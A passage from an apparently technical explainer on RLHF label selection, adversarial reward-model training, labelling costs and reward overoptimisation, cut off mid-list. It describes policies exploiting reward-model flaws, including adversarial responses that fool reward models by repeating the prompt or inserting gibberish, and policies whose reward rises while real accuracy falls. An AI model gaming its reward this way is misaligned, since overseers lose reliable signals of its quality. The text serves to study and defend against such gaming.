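But scores can be close for several reasons. The responses may be nearly identical, raters may be evenly divided about them, or the reward model may lack data. Two ensemble members average 50% if both predict 50%, or if one predicts 10% and the other 90%. A label is much more useful in the second case, but the near-tie rule treats both the same. The rule can also leave large errors uncorrected. In the table, B and D are only 0.1 apart, so the rule may select them. Raters would split almost evenly, since the true rewards are 0.2 and 0.1, and their labels would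 give the reward model no information about how badly it overrates both.

#### The pair with the most disputed preference

With an ensemble, engineers can compute each member's predicted chance that one response beats the other, then label the pair for which these predictions vary most. This rule is often called infomax. It uses probabilities because members can disagree about the size of a reward gap yet nearly agree on the win rate. For example, gaps of 4 and 6 imply win rates of 98.2% and 99.8%.

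In the table, infomax selects the pair B and C, because member 1 gives B an 89% chance of winning and member 2 gives it 25%. It ranks the pair A and D last because both members score D exactly half a point above A, which makes the variance zero, although 71% of raters would prefer A. The main weakness of selection by disagreement is that it gives low priority to pairs on which every member makes the same mistake.

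Infomax also uses labels to reduce uncertainty that is irrelevant to finding the best response. Two poor responses may have very uncertain scores, but learning which is worse doesn't improve the policy. Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, suggest that this is why infomax did very well early in their experiments but later fell far behind a rule based on Thompson sampling.

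#### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, tries each option in proportion to the estimated probability that it is the best. Double Thompson sampling adapts this to pairs. It draws one ensemble member at random and takes the response that member scores highest. It then draws members until one scores a different response highest, and raters compare the two responses. In the table these are B and C again. When two poor responses have uncertain scores, infomax can select them but double Thompson sampling does not, because no member scores either one highest.

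Dwaracherla and colleagues tested the rules on Gemini Nano, a small Google model. Gemini Nano produced 100 responses to each prompt, each rule chose two of them, and a simulator based on the much larger Gemini Pro labelled the pair. The ensemble had ten small networks on top of Gemini Nano's fixed internal representation. The policy never changed. To measure progress, the researchers had the reward model pick the best of 100 new responses and compared its choice with an ordinary response from Gemini Nano.

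Double Thompson sampling did best across five random seeds. It needed about 3,000 labels to reach the win rate that random pairs achieved with 30,000. It also beat Boltzmann exploration, which uses one reward model and picks responses at random, favouring those with high scores. On one prompt, the simulator preferred the first of two responses 57.5% of the time. After 40,000 labels, the reward model trained with Thompson sampling ranked the two responses correctly, while the one trained with Boltzmann exploration still did not.

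Two simulated labels on the same pair agreed only about 62% of the time on average, so the labels included a realistic amount of random disagreement. They did not include the effects of fatigue or haste, and the same simulator determined which policy had won.

Dwaracherla and colleagues also checked whether their ensemble's uncertainty was real by testing how well it predicted two labels at a time. Suppose half the members give a response a 90% chance of winning and half give it 10%. The ensemble then gives one win a 50% chance and two wins a 41% chance, because the first win makes the members that predicted 90% more credible. A single reward model that predicts 50% gives two wins only a 25% chance. The ensemble was much better than a single reward model at predicting two labels together but only about as good at predicting one, so an ordinary accuracy test would have missed the difference.

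Thompson sampling handles some shared errors better than infomax. Once labels have corrected the scores of B and C in the example, member 1 scores D highest, and the rule starts sending D to raters. If every member scores D highest, the rule stops after 30 draws without finding a different top response and pairs D with a random one. A good response that every member scores too low is less likely to be labelled, because it reaches raters only as one of those random partners.

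#### Exploration bonuses

An uncertainty bonus changes what the policy produces, whereas the rules above only choose among its existing outputs. This matters if the best kind of response rarely appears among 16 or even 100 samples. To create such a bonus, engineers can add the last-layer uncertainty estimate, used earlier as a penalty, to the score during label-collection rounds.

In *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) criticise such designs for the amount of computation they require. Optimistic methods with guarantees generally need confidence bounds on the reward, or a search over all reward functions that remain plausible. This is rarely feasible outside simple cases, such as rewards that are linear in known features.

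VPO avoids that cost, but the form of its bonus limits how far it explores. Differentiating J*(r) shows that the bonus pushes a response's score up in proportion to

the policy's probability of the response − the calibration policy's probability of it

The bonus has almost no effect on a response that is rare under both policies, however little is known about it. If training starts from the calibration policy, the difference between the two policies is zero for every response, and the bonus does nothing until labels have changed the policy. After that, it mostly reinforces changes already under way. This may partly explain why VPO's gains over DPO on the chat benchmark were so small.

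A potentially very large constant also weakens VPO's theoretical guarantee. With linear rewards, the total shortfall from the best policy over T rounds grows at most in proportion to √T, but the bound is multiplied by e^(2C + C/β), where β is the weight of the KL penalty and C limits the size of the reward function's weights. For C = 1 and β = 0.1, that factor is about 163,000.

### Keeping some labels random

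Any uncertainty-based rule can miss errors that all ensemble members share, so some of each batch of labels should go to random pairs of current outputs. Suppose a batch has 2,000 labels, with 200 reserved for random pairs. If 5% of the policy's responses have a flaw that no ensemble member detects, about 19 of the 200 pairs will contain one response with the flaw and one without it. If the policy learns to exploit the flaw and 30% of responses come to have it, that number rises to 84. Random pairs therefore catch a shared error more often as it spreads and does more harm, at least until most responses have the flaw.

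Random pairs are also the only part of the batch that can measure the reward model's accuracy on the policy's outputs. Infomax selects pairs on which the ensemble disagrees, so accuracy on those pairs would understate the reward model's overall accuracy. It would also be hard to compare between rounds, since each round's pairs are selected using a different ensemble. A tenth of the labelling budget is a reasonable starting share for random pairs. If they repeatedly reveal confident mistakes, engineers should raise that share, because the uncertainty estimate is then selecting the wrong pairs to label.

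### Fewer than 20,000 labels against 200,000

The largest reported saving comes from Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind. Their policy was a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on demonstrations but not on preference labels. They simulated the raters with a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. The prompts covered writing, coding, mathematics and other common uses, with 200,000 for training, 1,000 for tuning and 1,000 for the final evaluation.

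The reward model and the policy both changed after every batch of 64 prompts:

1. The policy wrote 16 responses to each prompt.
2. An ensemble of 100 small networks, or heads, predicted the outcome of every possible pair, and the pair with the most varied predictions went to the simulator.
3. The reward model learned from the 64 new labels. The heads learned from them too.
4. The policy trained on the labelled pairs and on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt.
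5. The policy then trained on responses to 64 further prompts, which only the reward model scored.

Each head combines a trainable network with a fixed random network. On responses like the labelled ones, the trainable network learns to compensate for the random one, so the heads give similar scores. On other responses, the differences between the random networks remain, so the scores differ. All 100 heads together add well under 5% to the size of the reward model. However, they all use the same underlying representation, so none can detect a flaw that the representation doesn't capture.

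With frequent updates, the policy's win rate in earlier online methods collapsed after a certain number of batches. Those methods adjust the probability of each response with a weight of p − ½, where p is its predicted chance of beating the other response in the pair. If p is 0.7, the two weights are 0.2 and −0.2. Asghari and colleagues add a small positive constant, which they call an affirmative nudge, to both weights. With an illustrative constant of 0.05, the weights become 0.25 and −0.15, so training makes the sampled responses more likely on balance. The nudge prevented the collapse without a lower learning rate. It may work by stopping probability from shifting to unsampled responses, as can happen in DPO.

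The comparison method, offline RLHF, collected all its labels on the starting policy's outputs and trained one reward model and then one policy. The full online method needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match offline RLHF's performance at 200,000. With random pairs, the online method still did much better than offline RLHF but not as well as with infomax, so the choice of pairs accounts for only part of the reduction in labels. Retraining from scratch after every 25,600 labels, which is closer to the rounds described in the previous section, also beat offline RLHF.

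Asghari and colleagues project a 1,000-fold saving at a million labels. This is an extrapolation. They fitted the curve

win rate = 1 − 0.5 × (n / a)^(−b)

to each method's results, where n is the number of labels and a and b are constants, and extended both curves. The projection compares a million online labels with a billion offline ones, which is 5,000 times the number of training prompts in the experiment. It is also very sensitive to the fitted exponents. Going from a tenfold saving at 20,000 labels to a 1,000-fold saving at a million implies that b is about 2.2 times as large for the online method. If the true ratio were 1.8, the saving at a million labels would be about 230-fold.

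The tenfold saving was also measured with the same simulator supplying the labels and judging the final policies, so a policy that had learned the simulator's quirks would have counted as a better one. Eisenstein and colleagues showed in their work on ensembles how much a separate judge can change the results. The offline method had a KL term, and the team kept the checkpoint that won most often on the tuning prompts, which protects against the worst overoptimisation. But the method had no uncertainty penalty, so the experiment compares online learning with plain offline RLHF and doesn't show how many labels a careful conservative pipeline would have needed.

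Infomax's strong performance here is surprising, because it fell behind Thompson sampling in 2024 experiments by some of the same researchers. One likely reason is that the policy was fixed in those experiments but improved during this one. A fixed policy keeps producing poor responses, and infomax keeps selecting them for labelling. As the policy improves, more of the 16 candidates are good, and most uncertainty about them is worth resolving. Asghari and colleagues don't report a comparison with Thompson sampling, which might have saved even more labels.

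Gleave and Irving's earlier test with human labels, by contrast, showed no benefit from selecting uncertain pairs. Engineers should therefore compare a selection rule with random selection on a few thousand of their own labels before relying on any published estimate of how much it reduces labelling.

### Searching for errors with an adversary

All these methods label responses that the policy already produces or is moving towards. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, train a second policy whose only purpose is to find responses that fool the reward model. Its reward is

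R₁ − λR₂, as long as R₁ is above a threshold

R₁ is the score from the reward model under attack, and R₂ is the score from another reward model. The threshold is the average R₁ of the starting policy's responses to the same prompt, and a response with a lower R₁ gets a much lower reward. Because λ is large (between 8 and 12), the adversary mainly searches for responses that have a very low R₂ but an R₁ still above the threshold.

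The researchers attacked three leading reward models and found a different weakness in each. A 27-billion-parameter Skywork model gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt. NVIDIA's 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model accepted gibberish in the middle of a long text, and its 340-billion-parameter model overrated text without punctuation. Human judges confirmed the error in 100% of the attacks on the Skywork model, 83% of those on the 70-billion model and 79% of those on the 340-billion model.

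To repair a reward model, Bukharin and colleagues add about 1,000 of these adversarial responses to its training data, each paired with an above-average response from the starting policy, and retrain from scratch. They label the adversarial response as the rejected one without consulting a rater. After two rounds, the attack no longer succeeded. On real preference data, policies trained against the repaired reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained against an ordinary one. In a simulated test, the highest gold score reached during training rose only slightly, so the repair mostly delayed failure. Adding more than about 1,000 examples made the final policy worse, possibly because the examples were too similar.

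Marking all of the adversary's finds as rejected saves labels but assumes that R₂ is right whenever the two models disagree strongly. The human judgements suggest that this assumption would be wrong for some of the attacks on the larger models. In the invented example, one member also scores response C high and the other scores it low, yet C is the best of the four responses. Sending the finds to raters instead would remove the assumption but require about 1,000 labels a round.

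In the same paper, the correlation between the two reward models' disagreement and the gold score was practically zero (−0.05) for ordinary responses from the starting policy, but −0.70 for the adversary's responses. Very large disagreement was a good sign of a bad response, while moderate disagreement was a poor guide to quality, which matters however disagreement is used.

Adversarial training took 672 GPU-hours in these experiments, compared with 224 for standard RLHF. It can also miss errors that both reward models share, as Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge, because the adversary gets no reward for a response that both overrate. For the attacks on leading models, they used a different reward model as R₂, which should share fewer errors with R₁ than another head on the same network would.

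### When greedy sampling is enough

Wu and colleagues argue that bonuses and uncertainty estimates may be unnecessary. They call their algorithm greedy because it uses neither. Each round takes one response from the current policy and one from the starting policy, obtains a label, and refits the reward model to all the labels so far. The next policy maximises the estimated reward minus the KL penalty. They prove that the algorithm's total shortfall from the best policy grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, T. As T rises from 100 to 10,000, the logarithm doubles, while the √T in VPO's guarantee grows tenfold.

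The proof uses a limit that the KL penalty places on the best policy. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the penalty has weight τ, the best policy can't make any response more than e^(1/τ) times as probable as it is under the starting policy. With τ = 1, this factor is about 2.7. If an excellent response has a one-in-a-million chance under the starting policy, the best policy would produce it at most about 2.7 times in a million, so a learner that never finds it loses almost nothing. Greedy sampling does well without discovering rare, excellent responses because a strong KL penalty makes them unimportant.

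The argument weakens quickly as the penalty shrinks. With τ = 0.1 the factor is about 22,000, so the best policy might give the brilliant response 2% of the time. With τ = 0.05 the factor is nearly 500 million. The same factor multiplies the bound on the shortfall, which becomes too loose to be useful. KL weights are often small in practice. Coste and colleagues used 0.01 and Wolf and colleagues 0.0001, although the range of rewards also matters, and theirs may not have been 0 to 1. In Asghari and colleagues' method, the KL term penalises distance from a moving average of the policy's recent weights. It therefore sets no fixed limit on the distance from the starting policy, and the theorem doesn't apply.

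The proof also assumes that the reward model can represent the true preferences exactly, that it fits the labels as well as possible, and that policy training reaches the exact optimum each time. A reward model that is too simple violates the first assumption, as in the earlier example of 200-word answers, and PPO can violate the last if the policy's responses become too uniform. Wu and colleagues prove a similar result for fixed data, without pessimism, as long as the data cover the starting policy's responses. In that result, the number of labels needed grows with e^(2/τ), so a weak KL penalty increases it even more.

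Their simulations support the theory in a very small setting, with six possible responses, five features and τ = 1. Greedy sampling learned at nearly the same rate as optimistic methods, with a slightly larger total shortfall.

The experiments on Gemini Nano suggest that the difference can be larger in practice. Boltzmann exploration worked best at low temperatures, where it nearly always picks the highest-scoring responses, but it still needed many more labels than Thompson sampling. Dwaracherla and colleagues also tried separate temperatures for the two responses, which at the extreme pairs the top-scoring response with a random one, much as Wu and colleagues' algorithm does. Using separate temperatures brought no improvement. A theorem about growth rates doesn't rule out a tenfold difference in labels, because it doesn't specify the constants. If the KL penalty is strong relative to the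 range of the rewards, engineers can reasonably start with greedy sampling and add a selection rule only if progress per label is poor. They have more reason to test a selection rule from the first round if the penalty is weak.

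## Comparing cost and label budget

Careful selection can reduce the number of labels that relabelling needs, but every round also requires training another reward model, doing another policy run and waiting for raters again. A static conservative pipeline instead uses one round of labels, a fixed ensemble and an uncertainty penalty. Which approach is cheaper depends mostly on how many labels each needs to produce an equally good policy.

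### What engineers pay for

In the static pipeline, engineers buy labels once, train several reward models on them, and score every response with every reward model during a single policy run. In the iterative pipeline, they buy labels in batches and repeat the training after each batch.

Suppose an ensemble pipeline and an iterative pipeline each get 20,000 labels. Training the ensemble's five reward models on all the labels takes 100,000 label-passes per epoch, where a label-pass is one reward model processing one comparison. The iterative pipeline collects 5,000 labels in each of four rounds and trains one reward model per round on all the labels collected so far. These models train on 5,000, 10,000, 15,000 and 20,000 comparisons, for a total of 50,000 label-passes per epoch. The iterative pipeline needs half as much reward-model training, but four policy runs instead of one.

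The batches can differ in size. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) explores increasing, constant and decreasing label budgets across rounds. Batches of 8,000, 6,000, 4,000 and 2,000 would take 60,000 label-passes, and the reverse order would take 40,000.

With equal batches and one epoch of reward-model training, the total costs are

Static: pN + maN + P + msS + W

Iterative: pN + aN(k + 1)/2 + k(P + sS + W)

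N is the number of labels and p the price of each. The static pipeline has m reward models, and the iterative one has k rounds. Training a reward model on one label for one pass costs a. A policy run costs P, excluding scoring, and produces S responses. Scoring one response with one reward model costs s. Waiting for one batch of labels costs W.

If both pipelines use the same number of labels, pN is the same in both formulas and cancels out. The label price can change which pipeline is cheaper only if one of them needs fewer labels.

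### A budget for 20,000 labels

*Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a human comparison costs about $1.30 and an AI comparison between 1 and 2 cents. For policy training, *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* (Zhu and Kang) puts the compute cost at $360 for SkyRL-SQL, a model that writes database queries, and about $500,000 for MiniMax-M1, a reasoning model. Both models were trained on tasks with checkable answers, so these figures are only a rough guide to the cost of an RLHF run.

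The budget below uses the $360 run and an AI label price of $0.0102. The other inputs are assumptions: $0.001 per label-pass, 200,000 responses per policy run, $0.0002 to score a response once, and no cost for waiting.

| Cost | Static, five reward models | Iterative, four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-model training | $100 | $50 |
| Policy training | $360 | $1,440 |
| Scoring | $200 | $160 |
| Total before labels | $660 | $1,650 |
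| Total with human labels | $26,660 | $27,650 |
| Total with AI labels | $864 | $1,854 |

With human labels, the iterative pipeline costs only about 4% more, because labels make up most of both budgets, but with AI labels it costs more than twice as much. The ensemble adds little to the cost in either case. Scoring with five reward models instead of one would cost as much as three extra policy runs only if scoring with one made up 75% of an ordinary run's cost, and cheaper uncertainty estimators reduce the expense further.

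### The label price at which the ranking changes

Now suppose the iterative pipeline reaches the same quality with fewer labels. It becomes cheaper once the label price exceeds

(extra cost before labels) / (number of labels saved)

If the iterative pipeline needs 10,000 labels instead of 20,000, it costs $1,625 before labels, $965 more than the static pipeline. Saving 10,000 labels makes up that difference if each label costs more than about 10 cents, so the iterative pipeline is cheaper with human labels at $1.30 and more expensive with AI labels at 1 cent.

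The next table gives the break-even price for three assumed savings, first with the $360 policy run and then with the $500,000 one.

| Labels the iterative pipeline needs | Break-even price, $360 run | Break-even price, $500,000 run |
|---|---|---|
| 18,000 | $0.49 | $750 |
| 10,000 | $0.10 | $150 |
| 2,000 | $0.05 | $83 |

The last row assumes the tenfold saving that Asghari and colleagues measured against offline RLHF. The saving against a pipeline with an uncertainty penalty could be smaller.

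When policy runs are expensive, saving ordinary human labels doesn't cover the cost of three more runs, but saving specialists' labels might. Zhu and Kang assume $100 for each high-quality human annotation, which lies between the break-even prices for the two larger savings. They note that this figure is a guess and that their argument would still hold if it were off by a factor of ten. The ranking here would change, because at $10 a label the static pipeline is cheaper in every row of the last column.

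The extra policy cost also depends on where each round starts and how long it trains. If each round continued from the previous policy and used a quarter of the training steps, four rounds would cost about as much as one full run. Wolf and colleagues found that restarting from the supervised policy was more reliable, so the budget includes four full runs.

### Waiting for raters

The budget so far leaves out the time spent waiting for labels. Nathan Lambert's online textbook on RLHF describes a typical contract for human preference data as weekly batches over six weeks, with a smaller contract costing about $500,000. That sum would buy roughly 385,000 comparisons at $1.30 each or 50,000 at $10 each. Teams spend the first weeks refining the instructions and usually discard more of the early data than of the later data.

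A weekly schedule suits relabelling only if the team can retrain within the week. Data companies plan their raters' time weeks or months ahead, so a team often can't postpone a batch until its next policy is ready. According to Lambert, teams new to the process can find themselves collecting comparisons from models they have little confidence in, because their contract requires them to continue. A team running the static pipeline also waits for its labels, but it can do all its training after the last delivery.

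Suppose each wait costs $10,000 in staff time and idle hardware. The iterative pipeline has three more waits than the static one, which adds $30,000. If it needs half as many labels, the break-even label price for the $360 run rises from 10 cents to $3.10, so the static pipeline is now cheaper when labels cost $1.30 each. At that price, the iterative pipeline is cheaper only if each extra wait costs less than about $4,000. Waiting can therefore cost more than all the computing in the small-run budget.

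### Human and AI labels

Banerjee and colleagues calculated the $1.30 estimate by dividing the $60,000 or more that a 2022 red-teaming project paid its crowdworkers by the number of samples. The estimate covers only the workers' pay. For 2026, Lambert gives a wider range of about $1 to more than $10 for a human preference, and less than 1 cent for an AI one.

Labels for simpler tasks cost less. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), human labels for hate speech in TikTok comments cost 8.3 cents each, and labels from GPT-5.2 cost about a tenth of a cent each. These prices are a poor guide to the cost of preference labels, because comparing two long responses takes more time than classifying a short comment.

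The price per label can also understate what a usable label costs. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), a study of what "they" refers to in a sentence, crowdworkers cost 41 cents per example. The researchers paid all the workers but kept only some of their answers, which raised the cost to 93 cents per usable example. If a preference dataset lost answers at the same rate, labels priced at $1.30 each would cost about $2.96 per usable label.

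#### Speed

The annotators in the pronoun study needed one to two hours for 100 examples. Comparing full responses takes longer. Gleave and Irving assume five minutes per comparison, so a batch of 5,000 would take 417 hours, or about a week's work for ten full-time raters. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* estimates that language models take seconds to minutes per item, although the researchers didn't time them. Many copies can run at once, day and night, so an AI judge could label the same batch between two policy runs and remove most of the wait.

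#### Agreement

Banerjee and colleagues checked how often an AI judge, gpt-oss-20b, agreed with each of two people on 50 comparisons per task. On helpfulness, the judge agreed with one person 72% of the time and the other 76%, and the two people agreed with each other 80% of the time. On summarisation, the judge agreed with them 78% and 66% of the time, and they agreed with each other 60% of the time. With 50 comparisons, each figure has a margin of error of at least 11 percentage points, so the differences could be due to chance.

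The two people co-wrote the paper and were not specialists in the subjects of the responses. Their labels can show that the judge resembles an ordinary careful reader, but not that it would agree with a doctor about a medical answer. Neither this check nor the price studies above measures how often human and AI preference labels match those of specialists.

The AI judge that supplied the training labels was a different model, Qwen-3-32B. It voted 32 times on each pair, with the order of the responses randomised, and on average about 92% of its votes on a helpfulness pair matched the majority. This figure measures the judge's consistency, and a consistent judge can still be wrong. In the lecture *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-Training Methods*, Lambert gives the rule of thumb that AI labels have less noise but more bias than human labels.

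The distinction affects how much repeated labels improve accuracy. Suppose individual raters are right 65% of the time and make their mistakes independently. A majority vote of five is then right about 76% of the time and costs $6.50 per pair. If an AI judge is right 75% of the time but makes the same label errors on every attempt, buying more votes leaves its accuracy at 75%.

#### Splitting the budget

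Because the judge costs so little, it seems reasonable to send it every pair and reserve people for the hard ones. In a lecture, Lambert cites later studies that support this compromise, but notes that none has mapped the best balance across all domains. Banerjee and colleagues tested a cruder split, mixing human and AI datasets without choosing which examples needed people. With a $13,000 budget, the mixtures almost never beat the better of the two sources used alone.

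Having people check the AI judge's answers can also save money, but it can weaken their incentive to work. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) studies raters who see an AI answer first and earn more when their final answer is correct. If the AI is nearly always right, a rater can accept everything and still earn almost full pay. The paper proves that if pay depends only on accuracy, keeping raters motivated to make an effort becomes arbitrarily expensive as the AI's error rate approaches zero.

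In one simple model, a rater who makes effort e, between 0 and 1, catches a share e of the AI's errors at a personal cost of e²/2. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, a reward of 5 for each correct answer leads the rater to catch half the errors. If it is wrong 1% of the time, the reward must be 50 to get the same result.

The proposed remedy is to insert tasks on which the AI's answer is deliberately wrong and pay raters a bonus for correcting it. If 5% of tasks contain planted errors and the bonus is 10, the rater again catches half the errors, and the average bonus is only 0.25 per task. This works only if raters can't recognise the planted errors. If engineers paid only for the time it takes to click "accept", they would get labels close to plain AI labels.

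### Published label counts

Developers have published few recent figures for human labels. The table gives the sizes of some public preference datasets. The first three counts come from Banerjee and colleagues and the last from *RewardUQ*.

| Dataset | Year | Comparisons | Labels from |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Reddit summaries | 2020 | 93,000 | People |
| Anthropic's helpful and harmless data | 2022 | 45,000 | People |
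| NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 | 2025 | 18,000 | People |
| Skywork's reward-model data | 2025 | 26 million | People and AI judges |

The 20,000 labels in the worked budget are close to HelpSteer3's total. Meta collected preference labels for Llama 2 (2023) in 14 stages. Lambert's textbook reports that, as of 2026, no open model comes with both its full human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. The cost of current practice at the largest laboratories is therefore hard to estimate.

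Skywork reached its much larger total by using AI judges as well as people. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes giving the judges nearly the same guidelines as the human annotators, and up to eight example comparisons. At Banerjee and colleagues' prices, labelling 26 million comparisons would cost about $34 million with people and $265,000 with an AI judge.

### What an extra label buys

In the static pipeline, an extra label improves the reward models and can also reduce the penalty. Under the last-layer formula for uncertainty, if many labelled responses already have a given feature, doubling their number reduces the uncertainty about that feature by about 29%. It doesn't reduce the uncertainty about features that are missing from the data.

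Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, found weak returns from training policies on more prompts. They collected more than 200,000 prompts and trained policies with PPO against fixed reward models. Rewards kept rising, while results on most reasoning tests improved quickly and then levelled off. This shows how little longer training achieves once a reward model is fixed, but it doesn't measure the value of an additional preference label.

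More reward-model data did help in the same study. Hou and colleagues varied the number of maths questions, up to 11,000, and the number of solutions to each, up to 40. They had the reward model choose the best of 4 or 64 answers to new questions. For a training set of a given size, more questions worked better than more solutions per question. If preference labels behave similarly, spreading 20,000 labels over many prompts would work better than buying several comparisons for each. But maths answers are right or wrong, so this experiment doesn't show how far the result applies to matters of taste.

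A more accurate reward model may improve a trained policy less than it improves best-of-n sampling, where the reward model picks among samples. In Hou and colleagues' experiments, the gains from policy training were much smaller than those from best-of-n. With the same 32-billion-parameter reward model, the gains from policy training also shrank from 4.4% to 1.9% as the policy grew from 9 billion to 200 billion parameters.

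*Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) found that extra prompts can lower overall performance. This happened when the share of newly collected training data rose from 10% to 20% or 50%, and the researchers attributed it to a shortage of good prompts. Aouad and colleagues' more recent theory, which concerns labels rather than prompts, implies that going from 20,000 to 40,000 comparisons on pairs chosen in advance raises the best attainable reward by only about 3.4%. At $1.30 a label, the extra 20,000 comparisons cost $26,000.

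Banerjee and colleagues measured how much models improved as more dollars were spent on labelled data. They trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to imitate the preferred responses, then applied DPO, and compared the models' outputs with reference responses. With AI-labelled data, most of the improvement came within the first few hundred dollars. Further spending helped little or made the models worse. When the budget reached $1,000, the helpfulness win rate of one model, Olmo 3, fell from 87.6% to 79.4%, and the share of its responses that stopped mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%.

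Human data needed a far larger outlay. On helpfulness, 10,000 comparisons from HelpSteer3, priced at $13,000, took two of the three models past their best results with AI-labelled data. On summarisation, human data never caught up. For Qwen 2.5, the first human summaries made matters worse:

| Human comparisons | Cost | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 41% |
| 230 | $300 | 20% |
| 3,000 | $3,900 | 31% |
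| 6,000 | $7,800 | 42% |
| 10,000 | $13,000 | 52% |
| 12,000 | $15,600 | 53% |

These results compare whole datasets, not just labellers. The AI-labelled data contained new responses from an 8-billion-parameter model, while the human data came from older or different sources. The trained models learned to imitate the responses as well as to rank them, and another AI model judged the outcome. A fair test of the labels would have people and the AI labeller compare the same pairs of responses.

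The source of the human labels also mattered. Every model trained on preferences inferred from Reddit scores did worse than its untrained baseline at some budgets, even though the scores came from human votes.

A small set of good labels can sometimes replace a much larger one. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) uses a small labelled set and a language model's internal activations to label further comparisons. In 250 comparisons, human judges preferred the resulting policy 76.2% of the time over one trained on 50,000 original labels, 100 times as many as in the small set. The test was small, and the method can also copy errors from the small set into the new labels.

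In the iterative pipeline, an extra label can also correct an error that all members of an ensemble would share, but extra labels help less with each round. Based on Wolf and colleagues' results, the last 5,000 labels in the example budget would probably help less than the second 5,000.

### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to compare a static pipeline that uses an uncertainty penalty with an iterative pipeline given the same number of labels. Coste et al. and Eisenstein et al. tested ensembles without relabelling, and Wolf et al. tested relabelling but did not compare it with a penalised static pipeline. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* acknowledges that online collection can overcome limits of a fixed dataset, but calls it more expensive and leaves it out.

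*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) is the closest in subject to this comparison. It proves results for pessimism with fixed data and for exploration with new labels, and reports that online exploration improved its models. Those gains don't show how relabelling would compare with an ensemble penalty for the same label budget.

The experiment would be affordable at the small scale of the worked budget. Both pipelines could share the first 5,000 labels, since both begin with responses from the supervised policy. The static pipeline would then need 15,000 more labels on that policy's responses, and the iterative pipeline 15,000 on responses from later policies. That makes 35,000 labels, or $45,500 at $1.30 each. Measuring the win rate between the two final policies to within 3 percentage points would take about 1,070 human comparisons and cost another $1,400. With the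 computing costs from the budget, the total is about $49,000. Repeating the experiment with other random seeds would cost more for the iterative pipeline, because each new policy produces different responses, which need their own labels.

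## How long each kind of protection lasts

The budget comparison above covers pipelines that reach the same quality, but a remedy can work well early in training and fail later. A remedy's durability is how far training can move the policy before true reward starts to fall. A durable remedy must also keep that distance from shrinking in later rounds and with stronger policies.

### Where true reward turns down

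The curves that Gao and colleagues fitted to their experiments give this distance. With d again the square root of the KL divergence, the slope of the best-of-n curve is α − 2βd. It reaches zero at d = α/(2β), where true reward peaks with a gain of α²/(4β). The slope of the reinforcement learning curve is α − β − β log d, so true reward peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) with a gain of β × e^(α/β − 1).

A remedy that slows the decline in true reward lowers β. The table shows the effect of halving β, using invented constants with α = 1.

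| Method | β | Turning point d | KL divergence | Gain at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 0.25 | 2.0 | 4 nats | 1.0 |
| Best-of-n, β halved | 0.125 | 4.0 | 16 nats | 2.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.5 | 2.7 | 7 nats | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, β halved | 0.25 | 20.1 | 403 nats | 5.0 |

For best-of-n, halving β always doubles both the distance and the gain. The extra distance is hard to use because reaching 4 nats takes about 150 samples per prompt and reaching 16 takes about 24 million. For reinforcement learning, halving β multiplies the distance by e^(α/β), which is 7.4 here.

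The reinforcement learning result is very sensitive to β. If the remedy lowered β to 0.3 instead of 0.25, the turning point would be 10.3 instead of 20.1, which is a KL divergence of 106 nats instead of 403. Engineers should therefore measure when the downturn occurs rather than trust a forecast from fitted constants.

Relabelling can move the turning point even if β stays the same. If the constants don't change and the distances from each round add together, as in Gao and colleagues' estimate, the turning point after k rounds is k × e^(α/β − 1). With β = 0.5, four rounds would reach d = 10.9 and a gain of 5.4, slightly more than the gain from halving β in one round.

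But distances add up only if each round continues from the previous policy, and Wolf and colleagues got poor results doing that. If each round restarts from the supervised policy, new labels extend the distance only if they give the next reward model better constants. Some overoptimisation remained after four such rounds.

Under the logarithmic rule of Aouad and colleagues, doubling the first batch of labels adds only about 0.7 nats of distance (up to a constant factor). Their scaling law still fit when they changed the model sizes, the noise in the labels and the optimisation method.

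Engineers can measure how long a protection lasts without a gold reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) uses win rates judged by GPT-4 and finds that the overoptimization curve from reinforcement learning also describes methods such as DPO. The curve fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. Engineers can therefore compare the win rates of several saved versions of a policy, each at a different KL divergence, to estimate roughly where the win rate starts to fall.

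The evidence on stronger policies is mixed. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, larger policies started out better and gained less from training, but their gold scores peaked at about the same KL distance as smaller policies' scores. The 2024 paper on direct alignment found that smaller models exaggerated simple features such as length more than larger ones did, and that correcting for length did not remove overoptimisation and may have made it worse. Neither study tests whether a stronger policy is better at finding errors that human raters miss.

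### Fixed and updated reward models

*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reports that a fixed reward model's protection lasted less than one training run. The team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on 10,000 maths problems. A reward model of about the same size, given the correct answer, scored each solution. From about step 120, the policy's accuracy on MATH500, a set of maths problems, fell from 58% to below 52%, while its average training reward rose to nearly 1.0, the maximum.

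In the paper's final results, the policy's MATH500 accuracy was 29.7%, down from 54.6% before any training. This drop is larger than the one in the paper's training curve, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The policy's scores on five benchmarks average 29.2%, although the paper reports 38.9%. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model also ended up well below its starting accuracy.

Cooper, the team's alternative, updates the reward model at every training step:

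1. The policy writes 16 solutions to a problem, and the reward model scores them.
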